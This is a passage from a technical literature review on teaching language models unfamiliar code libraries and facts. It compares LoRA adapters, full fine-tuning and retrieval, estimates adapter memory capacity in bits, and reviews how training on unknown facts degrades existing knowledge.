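Adding the library's source code to oracle context worked less well than providing examples. It made little difference on ndonnx, and on numba-cuda it lowered the scores of both Qwen and Llama to about 5%. The source files of the required functions made the prompts long, which may have distracted the models from the task.

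Training on the source code did even more harm. On numba-cuda, Qwen's pass@1 fell from 16.0% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without an error fell from 27% to 5%. In KOCO-BENCH, training on raw files had left the number of solved functions about the same. Source code mostly shows how functions work inside and seldom how to call them, so the models may have learned to write the wrong kind of program. Poor training settings could also have contributed. Synthetic programs for the same library made the models better at using it, so the kind of text matters here, apart from the amount.

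### Why NovelAPIBench gave a different verdict

Zhang and colleagues trained models on the same library they tested, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly trained on some functions and tested on others. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one of their two libraries and tested it on the other, the gain disappeared. Qwen scored 23.4% on ndonnx before training on numba-cuda and 23.6% after, so the models had not merely learned the format of the tasks.

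Liu and colleagues' smaller experiment is harder to reconcile, because training on the tested functions worked much less well than giving the untrained model their documentation. But the trained model had seen just two tasks per function. Qwen's programs for ndonnx used an average of 3.7 functions each, so 20,000 programs contained about 400 uses of each function. Liu and colleagues' documentation also included examples, and their tasks required fewer new functions at a time, both of which favour putting documentation in the prompt. The two studies are therefore compatible. Training can teach a model a library when it includes many varied examples of every function, but it is unlikely to outperform good documentation when it includes only a few.

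Some of the 20,000 programs may have been close copies of the test tasks. About 1% or fewer used exactly the same set of functions as any test task. The team removed these and the programs most similar to the test, then retrained Qwen on the remaining programs, about 18,000. It scored 46.6%, almost the same as the 46.8% it scored when the team removed an equal number at random.

### From 500 programs to 40,000

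The team also varied the number of training programs from 500 to 40,000, using DeepSeek-Coder on ndonnx. Scores kept rising as the number increased. Pass@5 was 33.3% before training, 50.6% with 1,000 programs, 61.5% with 10,000, 64.9% with 20,000 and 68.5% with 40,000.

Each doubling of the number of programs added 3 to 4 points, so each additional program helped less than the one before. The gains showed no sign of a limit up to 40,000 programs. They can't continue at this rate for long, because another nine doublings would take the score past 100%.

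The two experiments enlarged different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that larger corpora hinder learning. ndonnx had 179 functions throughout, and even 1,000 programs probably used nearly all of them. The extra programs gave the model new combinations of functions it had already seen, but few new facts. The model trained on each program only once, so the experiment did not test the effect of repetition. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, the team used the same test tasks at every training size. They did not repeat the experiment on numba-cuda, which has four times as many functions and would have been a harder test of how much an adapter can store.

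### Effects on ordinary programming

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Neither benchmark involves the two libraries. DeepSeek-Coder lost about 6 points of pass@1 on HumanEval after training on one library, and about 6 on MBPP after training on the other. The other ten changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.4. These losses are much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found in CODESYNC, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on HumanEval after SFT. Part of the difference may be that PriCoder trains in a single pass over varied programs that have all been tested.

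The three retrieval methods lowered pass@1 much more, by 8 to 32 points. One task was to check whether the keys of a dictionary were all in lower case or all in upper case. The search added numba-cuda functions to the prompt, and Llama wrote a program that tried to check the keys on a graphics processor. However, the system searched the private library for every request, even unrelated ones, in what Zhang and colleagues call a stress test. A system that searched only when a project used the library would avoid most of this damage. Similarly, a company could switch off the adapter for projects that don't use the library.

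### Two comparisons on better-known code

Two other studies from 2026 also found that fine-tuning did better than retrieval on specialised code, though in both the models had probably seen plenty of similar code before. Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026), in *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*, tested two very small models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B. GPT-4o wrote about 21,000 exercises with solutions for each of three subjects: general Python, scikit-learn and the image-processing library OpenCV. The team either trained a LoRA adapter on the exercises or retrieved the three most similar ones for each request, so both methods drew on the same text. The results were (pass@1, percent):

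| | Untrained | Retrieval | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder: general Python | 16.0 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| StarCoder: scikit-learn | 13.2 | 4.6 | 20.4 |
| StarCoder: OpenCV | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeekCoder: general Python | 30.5 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder: scikit-learn | 32.9 | 29.6 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeekCoder: OpenCV | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

The large gains on OpenCV come from only ten tasks, so a 30-point gain means the model solved three more. On the 152 scikit-learn tasks, LoRA helped StarCoder solve about 11 more but made almost no difference for DeepSeekCoder. Since both libraries are old and popular, the training may have given the models practice in writing complete solutions more than it taught them new functions.

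Retrieved exercises lowered both models' scores on scikit-learn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, retrieved programs helped much larger models with an unfamiliar library. Very small models may be worse at adapting an example to a different task. Freire and colleagues suggest that the retrieved examples led the models to add unnecessary steps.

They also compared embeddings to measure how similar each answer was to a reference solution. With retrieval, StarCoder learned from the examples what a scikit-learn solution looks like, and its similarity score rose from 62.8 to 74.5, but the share of tasks it solved fell by almost two thirds.

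This is a reason for caution about the second study, which relies mainly on similarity. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on Solidity, a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers collected 5,470 contracts with descriptions and used 4,376 for training and 547 for testing. Fine-tuning gave the best results, and retrieval was the best of the methods that left the weights unchanged.

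The main scores were BLEU and SolidityScore, a measure the team developed to compare the embeddings of the generated contract with those of the original. They chose these over unit tests because a contract often fails to compile when another file or the right compiler version is missing, even if its logic is correct. But the descriptions average only 62 tokens and the contracts more than 1,700, so a description leaves most of the contract unspecified. A model can therefore raise its similarity score by writing what Solidity programmers usually write, and fine-tuning on thousands of contracts prepares it very well to do that.

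Chen and colleagues also note that Solidity programmers often copy code from one another, so some training contracts may closely resemble test contracts. That similarity could help both retrieval and fine-tuning. The study is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning teaches the conventions of a specialised language, but much weaker evidence that the generated contracts work.

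## How much a LoRA adapter can hold

A larger corpus could produce a worse model because the adapter runs out of capacity. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because the ndonnx programs they added contained few new facts. Experiments on invented facts and real documents show that recall falls as facts are added, and that a higher rank usually helps. But direct measurements suggest that an ordinary adapter can hold far more than a framework's documentation contains. In practice, the limit seems to depend mostly on how well training stores facts in the adapter.

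### Phone numbers and false facts

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of many sizes on information that their models could not have known. One test used an invented phone book, where each entry asked for a person's number and gave a ten-digit answer, and the model had to reproduce every digit. The other test, CounterFact, used false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy. A phone number is like the name of a new function, because nothing the model knows helps to predict it. A false statement is more like a changed function, because it conflicts with earlier training.

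The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with ranks from 2 to 1,024 and training texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. At a fixed rank, scores stayed steady until the text reached a certain length and then dropped sharply, and the drop came earlier at lower ranks. With 8,000 to 14,000 tokens of false statements, scores kept rising with rank, though each increase in rank helped less than the one before. An adapter running out of capacity should produce this pattern.

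The training schedule could also explain this result. Every adapter trained for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, however long the phone book was, so an entry in the 20,000-token book came up about a twentieth as often as one in the 1,000-token book. Higher ranks did better on the same schedule, so size matters, but a larger adapter may also need fewer repetitions to learn an entry. We can't tell from this experiment whether an adapter was full or had seen each entry too few times.

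*How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training method can matter. In the paper's own phone-book test, a rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B recalled 47.0% of the numbers after ordinary SFT. An adapter of the same size recalled 96.1% when training concentrated on the tokens the model had not yet learned, so the first adapter must have had room for about twice as many numbers as it learned. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary SFT already reached 99.5%, and the new method made no difference.

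Their method uses the fact that a model that always picks the most probable token is certain to pick any token with a probability above one half. Further training on that token does nothing for recall, while a single token below one half can ruin the answer. Suppose a call to `tidelog` has twenty tokens. The model gives nineteen of them a probability of 99%, but where it should write `every`, it gives `every` 30% and `freq` 60%. The average loss is

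$$\frac{-19\ln 0.99-\ln 0.30}{20}\approx 0.07,$$

which looks like nearly perfect learning, yet the model writes `freq`.

### Measuring storage in bits

The number of phone numbers an adapter can store depends on how much information each one contains. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage in bits instead, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is $2^{11}$, each token contains 11 bits and each sequence contains 704.

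A model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Without any knowledge of the sequence, it needs at least 704 bits on average. The number of bits it has memorised is therefore

$$m(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;704+\log_2 p(x)\bigr).$$

Random text has no patterns to learn, so the model can save bits only by storing the sequence itself. Tan and colleagues added up $m(x)$ over training sets of several sizes and divided the highest total by the number of trainable parameters.

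They took the method from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained from scratch. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the older and better-known figure of two bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained whole models on invented biographies, and the models could use the stored facts to answer questions. Reaching two bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 100 exposures gave one bit.

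Tan and colleagues made their most thorough measurements on a tiny model with 2.2 million parameters, which they could afford to train for 256,000 steps:

| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
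| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Attention matrices carry information between positions in the text, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices process each position separately. An adapter on the MLP matrices stored one and a half times as much as one with about the same number of parameters on the attention matrices, and over four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Back and colleagues also found that MLP adapters stored more facts. A company that adapts only the attention matrices can therefore store much less than the parameter count suggests.

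Back and colleagues found that adapters stored the most text per parameter at low ranks, peaking around rank 4, while Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose from rank 1 to rank 16. The second result is better evidence about capacity, because Tan's team trained for much longer and checked that adding more data hardly raised the total stored. In the phone-book test, the training text never exceeded 20,000 tokens, so a high-rank adapter that could recall all of it would show low storage per parameter even if it had room for much more.

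There is less evidence for larger models. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. When the data far exceeds an adapter's capacity, the total amount stored can fall. After 16,000 steps, the adapter on the smaller Qwen had stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. Doubling the text again to 6,400 sequences reduced the total from about 1.2 million bits to nothing measurable.

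Part of this collapse comes from how capacity is measured. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model is fitted to ordinary text, so it needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence. The measure counts only reductions below 704 bits, so an adapter may have learned a little about every sequence and still score zero. That partial knowledge is not enough to reproduce any sequence exactly, so an overfilled adapter can be less useful than one trained on less data.

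### A framework's documentation in bits

Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The arithmetic below is rough and is not a published result.

Suppose `tidelog` has 4,000 functions, each with ten arbitrary details, such as the name of an argument or a default value. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million, which is generous for such a detail. The framework then contains

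$$4{,}000\times 10\times 20 = 800{,}000\ \text{bits},$$

or 1% of what the adapter can hold.

Raw files take up more room, because continued pre-training also rewards the model for storing their exact wording. According to Thinking Machines, an AI company, memorising typical training text takes at most about one bit per token. The largest corpus in KOCO-BENCH has about 400,000 lines. At ten tokens per line, that is 4 million tokens, which would need at most about 4 million bits, or 5% of the adapter's capacity. Unfamiliar code may be harder to predict and so take more bits to memorise, but even at five bits per token the corpus would fill only a quarter of the adapter.

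An adapter on the attention matrices alone would have a much smaller margin. It would have about a third as many parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B such an adapter stored only 0.53 bits per parameter. At that rate it would hold 7 or 8 million bits, less than twice what the largest corpus needs at one bit per token.

The same arithmetic makes it doubtful that the phone book filled the adapters. A ten-digit number carries about 33 bits, and an entry takes at least a dozen tokens, so the 20,000-token book contains at most about 55,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has over 5 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it should be able to hold nearly 200 times that much.

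The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Back and colleagues trained each adapter on 12,000 examples, counting repeats, while Tan and colleagues trained their Qwen adapters on about a million. Tan and colleagues also planted random eight-digit codes, each carrying 26.4 bits, in an ordinary SFT dataset and trained on it for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a code that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. It had plenty of room for them, since all 36 codes together carried less than 1,000 bits and the adapter had 2.2 million parameters. A model could likewise miss the -999 rule if the `tidelog` manual mentions it only once.

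### From 15 documents to 99

Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, varied the size of a real corpus using nested sets of 15, 25, 50 and 99 documents. The model was a compressed version of Gemma 4 E4B with adapters on the MLP matrices. It was trained first on the raw text and rewordings of it, then on question-and-answer pairs. Each fact had eight differently worded questions for training and two more for the closed-book test.

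| Documents | Rank | Learning rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 0.00004 | 71.1% |
| 50 | 64 | 0.00004 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 128 | 0.00004 | 64.0% |
| 99 | 128 | 0.00004 | 55.2% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00004 | 46.7% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00002 | 61.6% |

At rank 64, going from 25 to 50 documents lowered recall by 21 points. Unlike in the phone-book test, the number of training steps in the question-and-answer stage grew with the corpus, so each document got about the same amount of training in that stage. But the test also grew to cover every document in the set, and some documents had harder questions than others. In the 99-document run at rank 128, recall ranged from 48.0% on one group of documents to 60.2% on another. Comparing ranks 64 and 128 on the same 50 documents avoids this problem and gives the best evidence here that adapter size matters.

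With 99 documents, doubling the rank to 256 lowered recall from 55.2% to 46.7%. Figuerola Hurtado first suspected that the program was cutting off long training examples, but then counted and found that it had cut none of the question-and-answer pairs. Halving the learning rate raised recall at rank 256 to 61.6%. A team that tested rank 256 only at the old rate could easily have concluded, wrongly, that capacity was not the problem. However, there is no rank-128 run at the lower rate, so some of the 6-point advantage over rank 128 may come from the learning rate rather than the rank.

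### Telling saturation from interference

Recall can also fall because facts interfere with one another. A model that has learned `resample(log, every="10min")` might also write `every` when calling a related function whose argument is named `interval`, even though the adapter has room for both facts.

Figuerola Hurtado distinguishes interference from saturation by measuring the loss floor (the lowest loss that training reaches) and how often the model answers with a fact from the wrong document. Interference makes wrong-document answers more common but leaves the loss floor unchanged. Saturation lowers recall across all documents and raises the loss floor, without making wrong-document answers more common. At rank 64, the drop in recall from 25 to 50 documents was consistent with saturation, and doubling the rank reversed much of the drop.

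The wrong-document answers are a useful check for interference, but a rising loss floor is weak evidence that an adapter is full, because the learning rate and the training questions also affect it. In the same study, the floor was also too high when the learning rate did not suit rank 256. On 15 documents, it was 0.287 with one set of training questions and 0.046 with another, because the first set had long answers and a lot of trivia.

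Bit counts also suggest that these adapters were not full. The rank-64 adapter has 103 million parameters, which can hold about 200 million bits at two bits per parameter. The test for 15 documents had about 2,000 questions, two per fact, so 50 similar documents would contain perhaps 3,400 facts, or 340,000 bits even at 100 bits per fact. The raw text and its rewordings would take up more, but probably not the several hundred times more needed to fill the adapter.

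So "saturation" in this experiment probably means that this training method could not get more facts into the adapter. Thinking Machines similarly says that when a dataset exceeds LoRA's capacity, learning slows down rather than the loss hitting a fixed floor. A higher rank helps in that case, and a better learning rate or clearer training text can too. On the 15 documents, shortening the answers and removing trivia raised recall from 55.6% to 84.2% at the same rank. The test questions came from the same cleaned-up facts and were probably easier too, which would account for some of the gain.

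### Adapters against retrieval

The 84.2% recall was well above what retrieval achieved on the same 15 documents. When BM25 supplied five chunks to the original model, recall was 58.9%. Even with the chunk containing the answer in the prompt, recall was only 65.6%.

Figuerola Hurtado points out that the scoring favoured the adapter. A program compared each answer with a short reference answer, and the adapter had trained on thousands of answers in that style. The original model was more likely to phrase a correct answer differently and lose the point. BM25 found the right chunk among its top five for 86% of the questions, so the search failed much less often than the scores suggest. A judge that accepted differently worded answers could shrink the 25-point gap considerably. Each result comes from a single training run, but that matters little for a gap this large.

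Back and colleagues got the opposite ranking on two existing sets of questions about long documents. NarrativeQA has questions about stories, and its score measures overlap with reference answers. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about articles. The table shows scores out of 100 for the two larger models. For "merged adapters", the team trained one adapter per section of the document and combined the three that seemed most relevant to each question.

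| | Llama 8B: NarrativeQA | Llama 8B: QuALITY | Qwen 8B: NarrativeQA | Qwen 8B: QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.1 | 32.0 | 16.4 | 26.1 |
| One adapter | 27.1 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| Merged adapters | 22.4 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 46.3 |
| Retrieval | 29.2 | 63.8 | 31.2 | 64.5 |
| Whole document in the prompt | 33.8 | 70.2 | 35.2 | 72.9 |
| One adapter with retrieval | 32.2 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
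| Merged adapters with whole document | 38.8 | 69.2 | 37.2 | 76.3 |

Retrieval beat every adapter used alone, and putting the whole document in the prompt did better still. The two studies most likely got different results because of their test questions. Figuerola Hurtado tested the adapter on reworded training questions. The other study used the NarrativeQA and QuALITY questions, which other researchers had written. Many of those questions require combining distant parts of a text.

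When the full document was in the prompt, adding merged adapters raised three of the four scores, so the team recommends adapters as a supplement to documents in the prompt. One row of the results looks wrong, though, because on QuALITY a single adapter with retrieval has the same score as the adapter alone, to two decimal places, for all four models. The retrieved text may never have reached the models, or someone may have copied the wrong numbers.

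### Many small adapters

If one adapter can't learn everything, a company could divide the facts among several. Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book into eight parts and trained a rank-4 adapter on each, using as many parameters in total as one rank-32 adapter trained on the whole book. The small adapters stayed accurate, while the large one failed to learn much of the book. But if each adapter got the standard 1,500 steps, the eight together trained for eight times as many steps as the large one, and each entry came up about eight times as often. The extra training may therefore explain the result as much as the splitting does.

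The test program also switched on the right adapter every time. In a more realistic trial, the team trained one adapter on the introduction of each of 15 research papers, and a program chose an adapter for each question by comparing embeddings. This setup scored lower than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. Merging the three most likely adapters raised the score to about that of the single adapter.

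Even when the team merged only adapters that held relevant papers, the quality of the answers fell with each adapter added. This is a serious drawback for software, because one short program may use one module of `tidelog` to load a file, another to average the data and a third to plot the result.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

If limited capacity holds LoRA back, full fine-tuning should do better on large datasets. Biderman, Portes and colleagues found that it did for Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After continued pre-training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of HumanEval tasks. The best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, about as many as full fine-tuning solved after training on a fifth as much text.

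On a smaller set of programming questions and answers, with 73 million tokens, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when its rank was high enough. LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, while full fine-tuning scored 49.7%. At one bit per token, 73 million tokens would nearly fill a rank-16 adapter, and 20 billion would be many times more than even a rank-256 adapter could hold. The scores therefore fit the bit estimates fairly well, although a model does not have to memorise all its training text to get better at programming.

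Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets. High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the adapter had enough capacity and covered all the layers, especially the MLP matrices. It also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both methods puts one of them at a disadvantage.

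Work on new knowledge has found similar results. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that low-rank adapters on Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on questions about the news, while higher-rank adapters matched or slightly beat it. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B to plan tasks with a set of tools whose descriptions were not in the prompt, which is closer to learning a software framework. The rating of the plans rose from 3.77 at rank 8 to 3.88 at rank 32, then fell to 3.83 at rank 64. Such a small drop could be due to chance or to a learning rate that did not suit the larger adapter.

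Raising the rank increases computing time and can also make the model worse at other tasks. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with higher ranks learned more new facts about places but lost more accuracy on unrelated tests.

### What capacity cannot explain

In KOCO-BENCH, Jiang and colleagues found lower scores on frameworks with larger corpora after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning changes well over a hundred times as many parameters as a rank-16 adapter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Earlier training has used some of that capacity, but a corpus of a few million bits is tiny by comparison. The two methods also scored about equally well on these tasks, whereas full fine-tuning should have scored much higher if lack of capacity had caused the trend.

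Too little repetition may explain why both methods scored so low, since a rule that appears once in the corpus appeared only five times in training. It does not explain why scores fell as the corpus grew, because every corpus got the same five passes.

Clutter might explain it, if larger frameworks have a higher proportion of build scripts and internal code. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk, even though both saw each useful fact 100 times. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as much as without the junk. These models were trained from scratch, so the effect on a model that is already trained may be different. Harder tasks, longer training and interference between functions are also possible explanations.

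## Training on facts the model does not know

Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at things it already knew, even when it has ample capacity to store both. Nearly everything in a new framework's documentation is unfamiliar to the model, and a larger corpus contains more unfamiliar facts. Programming tasks also require existing knowledge of Python and its common libraries, so damage to that knowledge could lower the model's score on the new framework too. Researchers have studied this damage mostly with short factual questions, because they can check beforehand which answers a model knows.

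### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The experiment that most later work builds on dates from 2024. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions about people, places and works. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gave four categories:

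- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer was correct every time (24% of the facts).
- MaybeKnown: the most probable answer was correct only some of the time (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: the most probable answer was never correct, but a sampled one sometimes was (17%).
- Unknown: no answer was ever correct (36%).

They then trained the model on question-and-answer pairs with different shares of Unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The training pairs did not contain the test answers, so the model had to rely on what it knew from pre-training.

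The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its test score peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known training facts but few of the Unknown ones. With further training it learned the Unknown facts too, and the test score fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

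where $|D|$ is the number of training pairs and the two values of $N$ count the known and Unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half of the training facts are Unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4 points. In the actual runs with that mixture, the score fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training sets made from a single category give a clearer picture of the damage (percent correct):

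| Training facts | All test questions: best point | All test questions: 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions: best point | HighlyKnown questions: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Fifty passes over HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts did almost no harm, so the length of training alone does not explain the losses. The same number of passes did clear harm with WeaklyKnown facts and the most harm with Unknown facts. After training on the Unknown facts, the model missed almost half of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time.

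Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the Unknown facts from the training data. Both work well when fine-tuning is meant to teach a style of answering. They are of little use for teaching `tidelog`, because the Unknown facts are the ones the model needs, and stopping early would end training before it had learned them.

The team also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half of the training facts were Unknown, the retrained model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. A coding model trained this way might respond "I don't know" more often when asked about an unfamiliar function, but it would still need the documentation.

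The experiment used only one model, but later work supports the main finding. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that found the same effect in longer answers and in ordinary instruction data. It also describes a remedy better suited to new knowledge, which is to teach the model the relevant facts through continued pre-training before SFT, so that the facts in the SFT pairs are no longer unknown.

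### The peak at 240 examples

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) reported that the performance of Llama models peaked after training on 240 questions. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted facts into five groups by how often the model completed them correctly before fine-tuning, then trained on one group at a time, using anywhere from 60 examples to the whole group. Each run went through its data once.

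The test score is an average over five groups of other facts, sorted in the same way. For Llama-3-8B the results were (percent correct):

| Untrained model's success on the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, 20% of weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25 to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50 to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
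| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

The score fell sharply only when the model knew few or none of the training facts. It fell by half a point with facts from the middle group and rose with the best-known facts. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 14%, compares 1,920 examples of unknown facts with 240 examples from the middle group, so it combines the effects of more data and different data. For unknown facts alone, the loss was 9 or 10 points.

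Ye and colleagues report that the peak moved with the model and the training settings, so the number 240 has no special meaning. Each run made one pass through its data, so larger sets also meant more weight updates, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more facts from the effect of longer training.

More importantly, the test measured recall of facts from pre-training, not how many new facts the model learned. Ye and colleagues report that separately, as accuracy on the training questions. After training on 240 unknown facts, the model answered 12.1% of them correctly, or about 29. After training on 1,920, it answered 16.6% correctly, or about 318, which is roughly eleven times as many. For someone teaching a model a new framework, 240 examples would therefore be a poor choice, and the fall in the main score is the tradeoff for learning more new facts.

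Ye and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by resetting some weights to their original values. They ranked the weights by relative change,

$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|},$$

where $p_i$ is a weight before fine-tuning and $s_i$ is the same weight afterwards, and reset those with the highest values. Resetting 20% of the weights recovered nearly all of the loss from training on unknown facts. Accuracy on the training facts fell only from 16.6% to 15.2%, so the model kept most of the little it had learned.

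Researchers have concluded that up to 90% of the weight changes in supervised fine-tuning do not improve the model's knowledge. But the 90% is a share of the sum of relative changes, which depends heavily on weights that started close to zero. If a weight of 0.00001 and a weight of 0.1 both move by 0.0001, their relative changes are 10 and 0.001. Removing 90% of the sum may therefore remove many tiny changes, and the figure is a poor measure of how much of the training was wasted.

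It is also easy to reset too many weights. When 40% were reset, the score of the model trained on the 50-to-75% group fell from 57.7% to 6.9%, and at 60% every model stopped working. A team using this method would have to use a separate set of questions to choose what share of the weights to reset.

### Up to 3,000 facts in a rank-1 adapter

LoRA leaves the original weights in place, but an experiment by Pletenev and colleagues suggests that this does not reliably limit the damage. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1 to 3,000 new facts. Even with the largest set, the model got 98% of the new facts right, but its answers to many of the other questions in the team's collection of 21,036 became worse.

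The table shows the percentage of answers that became more or less reliable after training. The first two columns are for training on new facts alone. The others show losses when the team added known facts or rewordings for each new fact.

| New facts | More reliable | Less reliable | Less reliable, 1 known fact added | Less reliable, 10 known facts added | Less reliable, 10 rewordings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
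| 1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 24.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 9.6 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 25.0 |
| 3,000 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 | 14.9 | 25.3 |

When the model trained on new facts alone, losses exceeded gains at every training set size. The training facts were among the test questions and account for much of the 22.2% at 3,000 facts, which makes the gap there look small.

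The largest losses came from training on just ten facts. The model began to give the same few answers to unrelated questions. It named Alençon, a town in France, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers, and the number of different answers fell by half. It also stopped declining to answer. For 15% of the questions, the original model had said it could not find or verify the information, but nearly all the models trained on ten or more facts always gave an answer.

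Adding one known fact for each new one reduced the losses at every size except the smallest, though usually by only a few points. Adding ten known facts for each new one gave mixed results. It produced the lowest losses at 3,000 facts, but that model had learned only 48% of the new facts, which probably explains some of the benefit. Adding ten rewordings of each new fact helped the model learn all 3,000 but increased the losses at every size except ten facts.

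Results on the outside benchmarks were also mixed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs, scores fell as the number of new facts grew, and adding rewordings made the drop smaller. On MMLU, adding ten rewordings or ten known facts per new fact lowered scores. These additions also increased the number of training steps, which may have caused some of the decline.

The settings were unusual, and they probably made the damage worse. The adapter had rank 1, the smallest possible, and the learning rate was 0.001, twenty to a hundred times the rates in the other studies discussed here. At rank 1, an adapter can push the output of each matrix in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. A change that helps the model produce one new answer may push many other answers the same way, which would fit the spread of Alençon. Pletenev and colleagues do not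 report how the damage varies with rank or learning rate, so their results are better evidence that these settings are risky than that training on 3,000 facts must do this much damage.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original study, repeated the experiment on newer models and investigated the cause. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts fell about 15 points from its peak. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts, and they lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known less securely.

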